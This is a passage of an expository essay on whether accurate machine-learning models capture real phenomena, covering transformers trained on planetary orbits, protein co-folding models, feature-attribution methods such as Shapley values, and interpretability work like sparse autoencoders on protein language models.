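To test the network's structure, they trained it further on new tasks and watched how it generalised. In the first test, they trained 100 copies, each on a tiny dataset where the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that already worked with these quantities should give similar answers for similar solar systems. This one often gave different answers for similar systems and similar answers for very different ones.

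In the second test, they trained the network to predict the force on a planet. They then applied symbolic regression to its predictions, using a program that searched through millions of formulas for a simple one that fitted. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a crude method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar cases. This time, symbolic regression produced Newton's law in all five samples.

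Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five formulas were fitted to one fixed network, which computes a single function, so at least four of them must misdescribe it outside their own sample. The search may have found formulas that happened to fit 1,000 irregular predictions. The safer conclusion is that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

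A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could hardly have learned to infer *m*₁ from orbits. The researchers allowed for this in the test by including two correct forces from each test system in the further training, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/e*ʳ*, was still wrong.

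### Ellipses or forces

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a transformer can represent the forces if researchers change how it receives the data. Liu and colleagues first examined why the original network had failed. Instead of giving that network coordinates as numbers, researchers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin its own list of random values. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its trained values, the best weighted sum had an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. With positions represented this imprecisely, a network would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

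They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to handle their own small errors. The new networks predicted simulated orbits well, but this alone didn't make them represent forces precisely. Whether a network did so depended on how many past positions it received as input.

Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two:

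**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last corrects for gravity. In the units of Liu and colleagues' simulation, the acceleration **a** has size 1/*r*² and Δ*t* is 0.2. So gravity shifts the next position towards the sun by about 0.04 if the planet is 1 unit away, and by about 0.01 if it is 2 units away. A network given only two positions needs something like this correction, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve.

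Liu and colleagues found roughly this using linear probes, which leave the network unchanged and look for a weighted sum of its internal values that matches a known quantity. In a network given two positions, probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. In a network given a hundred positions, the results reversed, with about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The hundred-position network also made better long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ellipses being less sensitive to noise.

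Someone choosing the most accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that represents ellipses. The researchers tried a limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. A scientist studying an unknown law could try many limits but would need a reason other than accuracy to prefer the shortest.

The two networks might behave very differently after a disturbance, such as a collision that knocks a planet onto a new orbit. Two observations later, the two-position network has all the input it needs, while 98 of the other network's input positions still come from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise better to unfamiliar cases, but they present this as speculation. Their probes show that a network's internal values contain the force, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. The researchers also had to know what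 to look for, and they did not extract a law.

### Forces in an unaltered network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer represented forces better than the test showed, because training a network further changes what the researchers want to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and also applied a linear probe to the network before any further training. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions, and 0.05 for the network after further training.

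They then compared the network before and after the further training. Its early layers had hardly changed, but several deep layers had, and the units that changed most had become less informative about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow range of the new data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor results Vafa and colleagues got when they used our own solar system to train the network to predict both the size and direction of forces. It doesn't so easily explain the five wrong laws, because those came after further training on about 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass.

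The probe's success is also limited. Its forces were wrong by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression on its output gave 1/*r*² plus a leftover term involving the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/*r*². The researchers had also fitted the probe to the true forces, so the answers they gave it already contained the inverse-square pattern. The network contributed internal values whose weighted sum could approximate those answers.

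The same problem affects their results on simulated gases. In one simulation, the probe led to the formula *E* = 1.48*P* for the energy *E* at a given pressure *P*, close to the correct 1.5*P*. But the network had received the pressure as an input, so the result shows little more than that the network retained it.

Their supernova simulation is better evidence against relying on further training. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the energy in them. After further training, a network's energy estimates reached a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. The network had evidently learned the energy from the new examples, but a researcher who looked only at the final score might have concluded that it had encoded the physics from the start.

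Internò and colleagues tested whether information about forces is present in the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses that information when it learns something new. A network could contain the information, at least approximately, without using it in this way. Neither group took the most direct approach, which would be to change the internal values that seem to represent the force and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

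### A network with a place for the force

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had earlier recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on real observations, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained the network on 30 years of NASA data, which gave the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour, and tested it on the next three years.

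The model is a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a line between two points. One small neural network, the same for every pair, calculates a quantity from the distance and direction between the bodies and from a number for each body that training adjusts. The model uses this quantity for one body and its negative for the other. It then adds up the quantities acting on each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration. These steps are Newton's third and second laws, so the small network's output has to serve as the force and the adjustable numbers as the masses.

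The predicted accelerations had an error of about 0.2%. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the small network alone. Among more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of simplicity and fit had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The estimated masses had an average error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, because the data contain little information about their masses.

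Lemos and colleagues built their model on the assumptions that forces act between pairs of bodies, that these forces are equal and opposite, and that they produce acceleration in a known way. They also rotated the data at random so that no direction would be special. They did not specify that the force depends on the product of the masses or falls with the square of the distance, but they say the discovery was possible only because of the assumptions they did build in. Their model had a specific part in which to look for a force law. The ordinary transformer has no such part, so researchers have to search its internal values or train it to produce forces.

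The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months. This is odd for an explanation of a model, because the formula *g* was closer to the phenomenon *f* than to the model *h*. A perfectly faithful description of the network would have included its mistakes. The preference for simple formulas removed them, which was possible because the true law happens to be simple.

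### Molecules in altered proteins

Drugs often work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position in 80.5% of cases, and in 93.2% when told which pocket to use. It also mentions concerns that some test cases may be too similar to the training data.

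A program could achieve such results by modeling the attractions and repulsions that hold the molecule in place, or by copying the positions of similar molecules in similar proteins from its training data. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the protein. If they replace the parts of a pocket that hold a molecule, the molecule should shift or come loose, but a program that relies on its training examples might still predict the original position.

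In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested co-folding models by making biologically and chemically plausible changes to the models' inputs. The predictions often differed from what would be expected from physics, and Masters and colleagues suggested that the models may be overfitted. The test compares a model's predictions before and after a change, so it can be run without knowing how the model works inside. It is also harder to pass than an ordinary accuracy test, because the altered protein may have no close relative in the training data.

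Another benchmark, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, supports the suspicion that the programs rely on memory. The programs did better on new cases that more closely resembled their training data, however the researchers defined success. Some failures happened because a program never generated the correct position, and others because it generated the correct position but ranked another one higher. The researchers consider a shortage of data a major cause and point out that more data exist, including records of molecules that failed to bind.

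Despite both results, the programs may still have learned some physics. Their accuracy could come partly from physical regularities and partly from resemblance, with resemblance determining the prediction when the two conflict. But a drug designer might want to know what would happen if the pocket changed, and Masters and colleagues found the programs unreliable on that kind of question.

### Networks that agree with each other

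Some evidence suggests that accurate models do reflect how the world works. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares networks that process molecules, materials and proteins. Although the networks differ in their inputs, training tasks and designs, the paper finds that their internal representations are significantly similar and become more similar as the networks' performance improves. It interprets this as a sign that the networks are learning a common representation of physical reality.

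Researchers can't compare two networks' internal values one by one, because the values have no shared meaning. Instead, they often run both networks on the same molecules and record which molecules produce similar internal values in each network. If both networks produce values for ethanol that are closer to those for methanol than to those for benzene, their representations match on that comparison. The more of these comparisons match, the more similar the representations are.

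Convergence of this kind is evidence that the shared features don't come from the design of a particular network. If ten networks with little in common all group molecules in the same way, the grouping probably reflects something in the data. It is less clear whether that is a property of the molecules or a quirk of the dataset. The COVID-19 networks described earlier responded to letters on X-rays, and other networks trained on those images might have converged on the letters too, even if their designs were different. Scientific datasets can also share quirks, such as an excess of molecules that are easy to make.

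The orbit experiments also give reason to doubt that accurate models work the way the world works. Among Liu and colleagues' networks, those that predicted orbits better represented the ellipse more precisely and the force less precisely. If researchers had compared the best orbit predictors from many laboratories, they might have found them converging on Kepler's ellipse. The ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, but the networks would not have converged on the force that causes it.

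Networks with similar representations can also compute differently. Clock networks and Pizza networks both place the numbers on a circle, so their representations could look nearly identical, even though Clock networks multiply coordinates and Pizza networks average them. Convergence would be better evidence of shared structure if the networks also responded alike, and correctly, to changes in the phenomenon, as in the test with altered proteins.

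### What makes a match more likely

Constraints on the network matter, because Zhong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both got different internal structures from the same kind of data by changing only the network. For addition, more data couldn't have determined which algorithm the networks would use, because both algorithms can get all 3,481 possible sums right. Limiting a network to the last two observations suits gravity, because its pull on a planet depends on where things are now, but the same limit would make a medical model inaccurate if a patient's risk depended on an illness from twenty years ago.

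The variety of the data probably matters more than the amount. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems but left out the pull of planets on each other, so every orbit was undisturbed. Kepler's ellipses describe such orbits perfectly, so nothing in the data favoured forces over ellipses. Lemos and colleagues had only one solar system, but its planets and moons disturb one another, and no set of fixed ellipses fits them exactly. Lemos and colleagues also built in much more physics, so the data may not explain all of the difference between the two results. Training Vafa and colleagues' transformer on planets that disturb one another would help to show how much the data explains.

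Training also does little to make a network represent details that don't affect its predictions. For example, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello until the networks nearly always proposed legal moves, then trained one further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

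Whether a model matches the phenomenon therefore depends partly on what one wants to know. A network that represents ellipses has the right structure for questions about the shape of an orbit, but not for predicting what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. By Newton's laws, a planet on a circular orbit would then escape, and extending its old path would not predict that. Liu and colleagues' two-position network would probably also fail, because the sun had the same mass in all of its training examples. The network could learn how the force depends on distance but not on the sun's mass.

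## When does a feature's importance describe the model, and when the world?

Most scientists who want to learn from an accurate model calculate how much each of its inputs, or features, matters and rank them, rather than searching the model's internal values for forces or circles. But calling a feature important can be a claim about how the model computes its predictions, which measurements go together in the data, or what causes the outcome. An invented example shows how much these claims can differ.

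Suppose researchers study a large group of smokers. They record how much each person smokes (*x*₁), how stained their fingers are (*x*₂) and how damaged their lungs are (*y*). Smoking and staining each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Smoking causes the stains. Apart from random noise, it is also the only cause of the lung damage, so *y* equals *x*₁ plus noise.

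Model A returns *x*₁. Model B returns 0.9*x*₂, which is the average amount of smoking among people with that much staining. The variance of their actual smoking around this average is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so B's mean squared error is 0.19 higher than A's.

### Sharing the credit for a prediction

One of the most popular measures of importance comes from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. His solution imagines the members joining one at a time and gives each the amount by which their arrival raises the earnings, averaged over every possible order of arrival. For a trained model *h*, the features are the members and the prediction is the earnings. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

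φᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *M* is the number of features, the sum runs over all *M*! orders, and *S* is the set of features that come before *i* in a given order. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known.

The difficulty is in calculating *v*(*S*), because a model can't run with features missing. The marginal rule fills in the missing features with values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The conditional rule fills them in with values from people who match the known ones:

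marginal: *v*(*S*) = E[*h*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*h*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

Take a smoker for whom *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. Model A predicts 1 for this person, and its average prediction is 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to share. If smoking comes first, it gets the whole unit under either rule. If staining comes first, the marginal rule gives it nothing, because the average amount of smoking in the population is 0. The conditional rule gives it 0.9, because people with this much staining smoke 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.1 for smoking. Averaging over the two orders, and doing the same for model B, gives these values:

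| | Smoking | Staining |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Model A, conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Model B, marginal | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model B, conditional | 0.405 | 0.495 |

The conditional rule gives staining a value of 0.45, nearly half of the credit for A's prediction, although A never uses it. This value reflects the fact that smokers with more heavily stained fingers tend to have more damaged lungs. The marginal value of 0 reflects the fact that A ignores staining. Scrubbing the stains off, or adding more with dye, would leave the damage unchanged, because *y* depends only on *x*₁ and noise. The marginal value agrees with this lack of effect only because A happens to rely on the real cause. B's marginal values give all the credit to staining, even though scrubbing would still not change the damage.

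### Partial dependence

A Shapley value concerns one prediction. Partial dependence, which Friedman proposed in 2001, instead shows how a model's average prediction changes with a feature:

PD(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*, person *i*'s other features)

To draw the curve for staining, a researcher sets everyone's staining to *x*, leaves their smoking unchanged, runs the model on all *n* people and averages the predictions. The researcher then repeats this for other values of *x*. Model A gives a flat line at 0, and model B gives a line with a slope of 0.9.

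The conditional version averages the predictions only over people whose staining really is *x*. For model A it gives 0.9*x*, which is also the average lung damage of people with that much staining. So a researcher can use A to learn how average lung damage varies with staining, even though A ignores staining.

### True to the model or to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are better in general. Using an American health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional values did, because it correlates with features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help expose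 a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as race, that its builders excluded.

They recommend marginal values for someone refused a loan by a bank's model. To test this, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. They then replaced the features with their averages, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, but this result was guaranteed because their model computes the log odds of default as a weighted sum of the features. In such a sum, the marginal value of a feature is β(*x* − μ), where β is its weight and μ its average, and replacing *x* with μ lowers the log odds by exactly that amount.

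They recommend conditional values for biological discovery. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They trained a lasso, a weighted sum with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. A lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, and these may be the wrong ones. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40.

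Chen and colleagues describe conditional values as true to the data, but they wanted to find causes. Conditional values helped because they spread credit over each group of correlated genes, including those that had no effect. That is useful for choosing which genes to test in the lab, but it doesn't show which genes in a group have an effect. Marginal values did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours.

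### Do marginal values describe the model?

A feature can have a positive marginal value even if increasing it would not raise the prediction, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credit it assigns adds up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit that its own function would get alone.

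Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear when features are correlated. For example, model A is *x*₁ plus a function of *x*₂ (staining) that is always 0, yet staining gets a conditional value of 0.45.

Even in a model with one feature, the feature's attribution doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, and one applicant's score is 0.2 above the average. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to that difference, so income's attribution is 0.2. But near her income, a flexible model's score could either rise or fall as income increases, with scores at other incomes keeping the average the same. A pay rise would help her in one case and hurt her in the other, and the attribution would be the same.

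Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and state it in the language of medical tests. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way, such as rising with income. The sensitivity of their rule is its lowest chance, over all the models in question, of detecting the behaviour when it is present. Its specificity is its lowest chance of not reporting the behaviour when it is absent. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as those of reasonably large neural networks do, then

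specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that ignores the model and reports the behaviour 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem is about the worst case, and it doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly. Trained networks might also be better behaved than the functions in the proof. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case in question, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much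 better on tables of data, but no method worked well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on how well a treatment worked. But a Shapley value can be zero even when the model's output depends on the feature. They propose changing the feature many times and watching the output. For models whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs could check whether any of ten pixels matters, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect. A marginal Shapley value does describe the model, but it averages over a population, so it may be a poor guide to how the model would respond to a change in one person's record.

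### Auditing a model and learning from it

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) attributes the disputes over these methods to a confusion between two goals. An auditor wants to understand the model, including how it behaves on inputs that never occur, and compares it with what they already know or with legal and ethical standards. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about the phenomenon, and so has to trust it to some extent. Freiesleben and colleagues think a scientist should audit and improve a model several times before relying on it this way.

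Since a network's individual weights usually don't stand for anything, Freiesleben and colleagues propose learning from its predictions as a whole. They use a property descriptor, a calculation that takes a trained model and answers a question about the distribution of the data. In their example, a researcher uses records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, to study how pupils' grades in mathematics are related to their grades in Portuguese. Her network predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded attributes with a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone.

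1. She states the question as a property of the distribution. Here it is E[*Y* | *X*ₚ], the average mathematics grade *Y* of pupils with a given Portuguese grade *X*ₚ.
2. She checks that a perfect model could answer it. The model with the smallest possible mean squared error, *m*, returns the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given set of attributes. Averaging *m* over all pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, so E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]. This requires knowing how the other attributes vary among those pupils.
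3. She applies the same calculation to her trained model *h*, which gives E[*h*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]. The calculation has to be continuous, so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
4. She estimates this from the records by averaging the network's predictions for pupils with each Portuguese grade. She adds copies of the records with the grade moved by up to three points, because she believes that grades vary this much from day to day and teacher to teacher.
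5. She calculates how uncertain the estimate is.

Laura's descriptor is the conditional version of partial dependence. Unlike ordinary partial dependence, it must be close to the truth if the model's error is close to the minimum. The mean squared error of *h* exceeds the minimum by the average of (*h* − *m*)², and averaging *h* and *m* within groups of pupils can't increase the mean squared gap between them. In the lung example, B's error is 0.19 above the minimum, so its conditional curves have a mean squared error of at most 0.19. For smoking, B gives 0.81*x* instead of *x*, so the mean squared gap is 0.19², or about 0.04.

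Ordinary partial dependence pairs each value of staining with every person's smoking level, including combinations such as heavy smoking with unstained fingers. In the real group, smoking and staining are within 1.34 of each other for 99.7% of people. When values are paired at random, about a third of pairs are further apart than that. Suppose model C returns *x*₁ + 1 for pairs more than 1.34 apart and *x*₁ for all others. Its mean squared error is less than 0.003 above A's, but its partial dependence on staining rises from about 0.18 at average staining to about 0.75 at two standard deviations above average, while A's stays at 0. At the same two points, C's conditional curve differs from A's by less than 0.01.

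The same problem affects permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one feature among the people in the data and measures how much the model's error rises. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that this can be highly misleading when features depend on each other. Shuffling smoking raises A's mean squared error by 2. Shuffling it only among people with equally stained fingers raises the error by just 0.38, because those people smoke similar amounts. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) discusses such restrictions and also derives importance measures from accumulated local effects, which move each person's feature only a short way from its real value and add up the resulting changes in the prediction.

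One objection to Laura's method is that she could average the recorded mathematics grades directly. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this and advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to get the answer. A model helps when there is plenty of data on features but little on outcomes, for instance if thousands of pupils have a Portuguese grade but haven't yet taken the mathematics exam. They also admit that estimating how features vary together can be harder than making the original predictions.

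Their account is compatible with Oh and Jin's argument because it concerns knowledge of a distribution, not of the mechanism behind it. The distribution may also be specific to one dataset. For example, a conditional measure would correctly assign importance to the letters on the chest X-rays that misled the COVID-19 networks, since the letters were associated with the diagnosis in those images.

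### Uncertainty from the data and from training

Laura's estimate can be wrong in two ways. Estimation error comes from averaging over a limited number of pupils. Model error comes from using *h* instead of the perfect model *m*. If *g* is the descriptor, the expected squared model error over all the training sets she might have had is

(*g*(*m*) − E[*g*(*h*)])² + Var[*g*(*h*)]

The first term is the square of the bias, which is how far the average answer is from the truth, and the second is how much the answer varies from one training set to another. To estimate this variation, Laura repeatedly resamples her data, retrains the network and recalculates the curve. Her 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard deviations. It is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, and wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from model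 error.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) similarly distinguishes a feature's importance in one fixed model from its average importance over the models that a learning process would produce. An interval computed as if the model were fixed is too narrow for conclusions about the process that generated the data.

Retraining measures the variance but not the bias. If a training procedure always produced model B, every refit would give the same conditional curve for smoking, 0.81*x*, and the interval would be very narrow and wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore have to assume that the learning procedure is correct on average, which they concede is a strong and untestable assumption. They add that resampling may also understate the variance.

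### Equally accurate models that disagree

If staining matched smoking exactly, a model could return *x*₁, *x*₂ or the average of the two and make identical predictions for every smoker. But the marginal Shapley values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ for a person at (1, 1) would be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each, respectively. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses models like these to show that when features duplicate each other, the data can't determine which of them a model should use.

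A near match has almost the same effect. If the correlation were 0.99, the best model based on staining would have a mean squared error only 0.02 above A's. With a noise variance of 1 and 200 test cases, the staining model would score better than A by chance about one time in six. Someone who chose the model with the better score would then conclude that staining is what matters.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a short proof. They call a ranking of features faithful if it reflects how much the model relies on each, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it ranks every pair. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" for a different property.) Suppose the same training procedure produces two equally good models, one relying more on smoking and the other more on staining. A faithful ranking has to put smoking first for one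 model and staining first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

The proof is simple, so its importance depends on how often good models disagree like this. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, but a change in ranking can be trivial. If smoking and staining have a correlation of 0.99, their conditional values are 0.505 and 0.495 in model A, and about 0.49 and 0.50 in the model based on staining. The order changes, but the differences are too small to matter. The marginal values, by contrast, change from 1 and 0 in model A to 0 and 0.99 in the staining model.

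Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, at least 25 in their workflow, and averaging each feature's importance. For each pair of features, they divide the average difference in importance by its standard error and treat the pair's order as unstable if the result is below 1.96. This keeps a scientist from building a theory on a single random seed, but it doesn't bring the ranking closer to the causes. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, a stable result can still answer the wrong question. Averaging over models that rely on smoking and models that rely on staining could produce a stable tie, although only smoking damages the lungs.

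### From the data to causes

Raskutti and colleagues compare kinds of importance by defining when a feature is irrelevant. It is irrelevant to a model if changing it never changes the prediction. It is irrelevant in the data if it carries no information about the outcome, either by itself or once we know the other features. It is causally irrelevant if no intervention on it would change the outcome.

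Even the two senses that concern the data can give very different results. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a feature's marginal importance as how much it reduces the prediction error by itself, and its conditional importance as how much it reduces the error once all the other features are known. In the lung example, staining alone reduces the mean squared error by 0.81, but it reduces the error by 0 once smoking is known. Smoking alone reduces the error by 1, and by 0.19 once staining is known.

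Looking for features that still matter once the others are known works for staining, but it is not a reliable way to find causes in general. Suppose smoking damages lungs only by depositing tar, and researchers also measure the tar. Smoking then adds nothing to the prediction, but it is still a cause. Looking at features one at a time can also fail. If each switch of the staircase lamp is up half the time, independently of the other, then knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, even though flipping either switch always turns the lamp on or off.

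Chen and colleagues call marginal Shapley values "interventional", which is confusing because the intervention is on the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses assumptions about which features cause which. For model B, this approach gives smoking 0.405 of the credit, since smoking more would stain the fingers and so raise the prediction, and gives staining the remaining 0.495. These values correctly describe what causes B's prediction, but staining does not affect the lungs. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that much of the work on causality in interpretable machine learning likewise concerns effects on predictions.

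Importance in the data can reveal causes under some conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if researchers assign a feature's values at random, the feature is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it doesn't affect the outcome. For example, if experimenters dyed randomly chosen people's fingers, the link between staining and lung damage would disappear.

Without an experiment, partial dependence can still give a causal effect if the model is the best possible one and its other features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, those features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and must not include the feature's own effects. Model A's flat curve for staining is correct because A takes smoking into account. If nobody had recorded smoking, B would be the best possible model, but its curve would wrongly suggest that staining damages the lungs, and examining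 B or its accuracy would not expose the mistake.

Even with experimental data, researchers have to decide which effect they mean. Biologists can suppress one gene at a time and record how the activity of the others changes. Raskutti and colleagues note that a model trained on such data may look successful because it has learned how cells respond to any disturbance, not what suppressing a particular gene does. They also suggest that if suppressing one gene changes a second only through a third, the first might be a poor drug target for changing the second. That seems too strict, because a drug targeting the first gene would still change the second through the third, as long as the third responded in patients as it had in the laboratory.

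## Can looking inside a model reveal something new about the world?

A network that predicts better than any expert may have learned a regularity that no expert knows. Importance rankings can miss such a regularity if it lies in a combination of inputs, such as a pattern spread along a protein. Some researchers therefore look for it in the network's internal values, often with sparse autoencoders, which turn those values into a longer list of mostly inactive features. (These learned features are different from the input features that importance measures rank.)

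### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, thought that finding such regularities could be the whole purpose of an AI system, an idea he called "microscope AI". Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. People would train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. With Google Translate, for example, people would study the network to gain the knowledge of languages it had picked up, rather than use it to get translations.

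Olah's reason was safety. Many safety researchers worry about AI agents, which take actions in the world, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal could do great harm. People could learn from a microscope without letting it act. But Olah expected agents to be more competitive, and he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as checking a system for faults before its release.

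Hubinger also quotes an essay in which Olah wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Even if that is true, understanding the data may not mean understanding the phenomenon. Someone who fully understood the COVID-19 networks described earlier would learn that infected patients' X-rays carried different letters, which is a fact about the images, not the disease.

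According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improved, until they reached about human level. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay clear but become alien to people. If he was right, a microscope would be hardest to use on the models that have learned the most that people don't know.

Four projects, on proteins, genomes, Alzheimer's disease and chess, come close to learning about the world by looking inside a model. In the three biology projects, researchers found features that match what biologists already knew, which is evidence that the method can identify what the network has learned. Claims that go beyond existing knowledge need separate evidence.

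### Gaps in a protein database

ESM-2 is a language model for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. During training, it learned to fill in hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, turning the 320 units in each of its six layers into 10,240 features.

To find out what the features responded to, they used Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of proteins, such as the places where other molecules bind. They compared every feature with 433 kinds of label and gave each pair a score:

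F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of amino acids carrying the label among those that activate the feature, and *R* is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. Simon and Zou counted a feature and a label as a match if F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 of the original units. The features covered up to 143 kinds of label, and the units covered up to 15.

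The definition of *R* is generous. One feature is active at just two positions in each of 45 tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. If *R* were the share of labelled amino acids that the feature finds, it would be 0.011 and F1 would be about 0.02. Because *R* counts whole regions instead, both equal 1. That is reasonable for a feature that responds to a landmark, but it means a matching feature may not represent where the region begins and ends. The comparison with the original units is still fair, because Simon and Zou scored both the same way.

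All of these labels were already in Swiss-Prot. To find something new, Simon and Zou looked at proteins that activated a feature strongly but lacked the expected label. One feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label except one. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for this protein in another database, InterPro. They found a missing label for a larger region, the peptidase S1 domain, in the same way.

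These two findings were missing from Swiss-Prot but already known in biology. InterPro identifies protein families largely by comparing sequences with statistical profiles of known members, so an older and simpler technique had already found both. InterPro confirmed only that the motif and the domain were somewhere in the proteins, not that they were where the features had been active.

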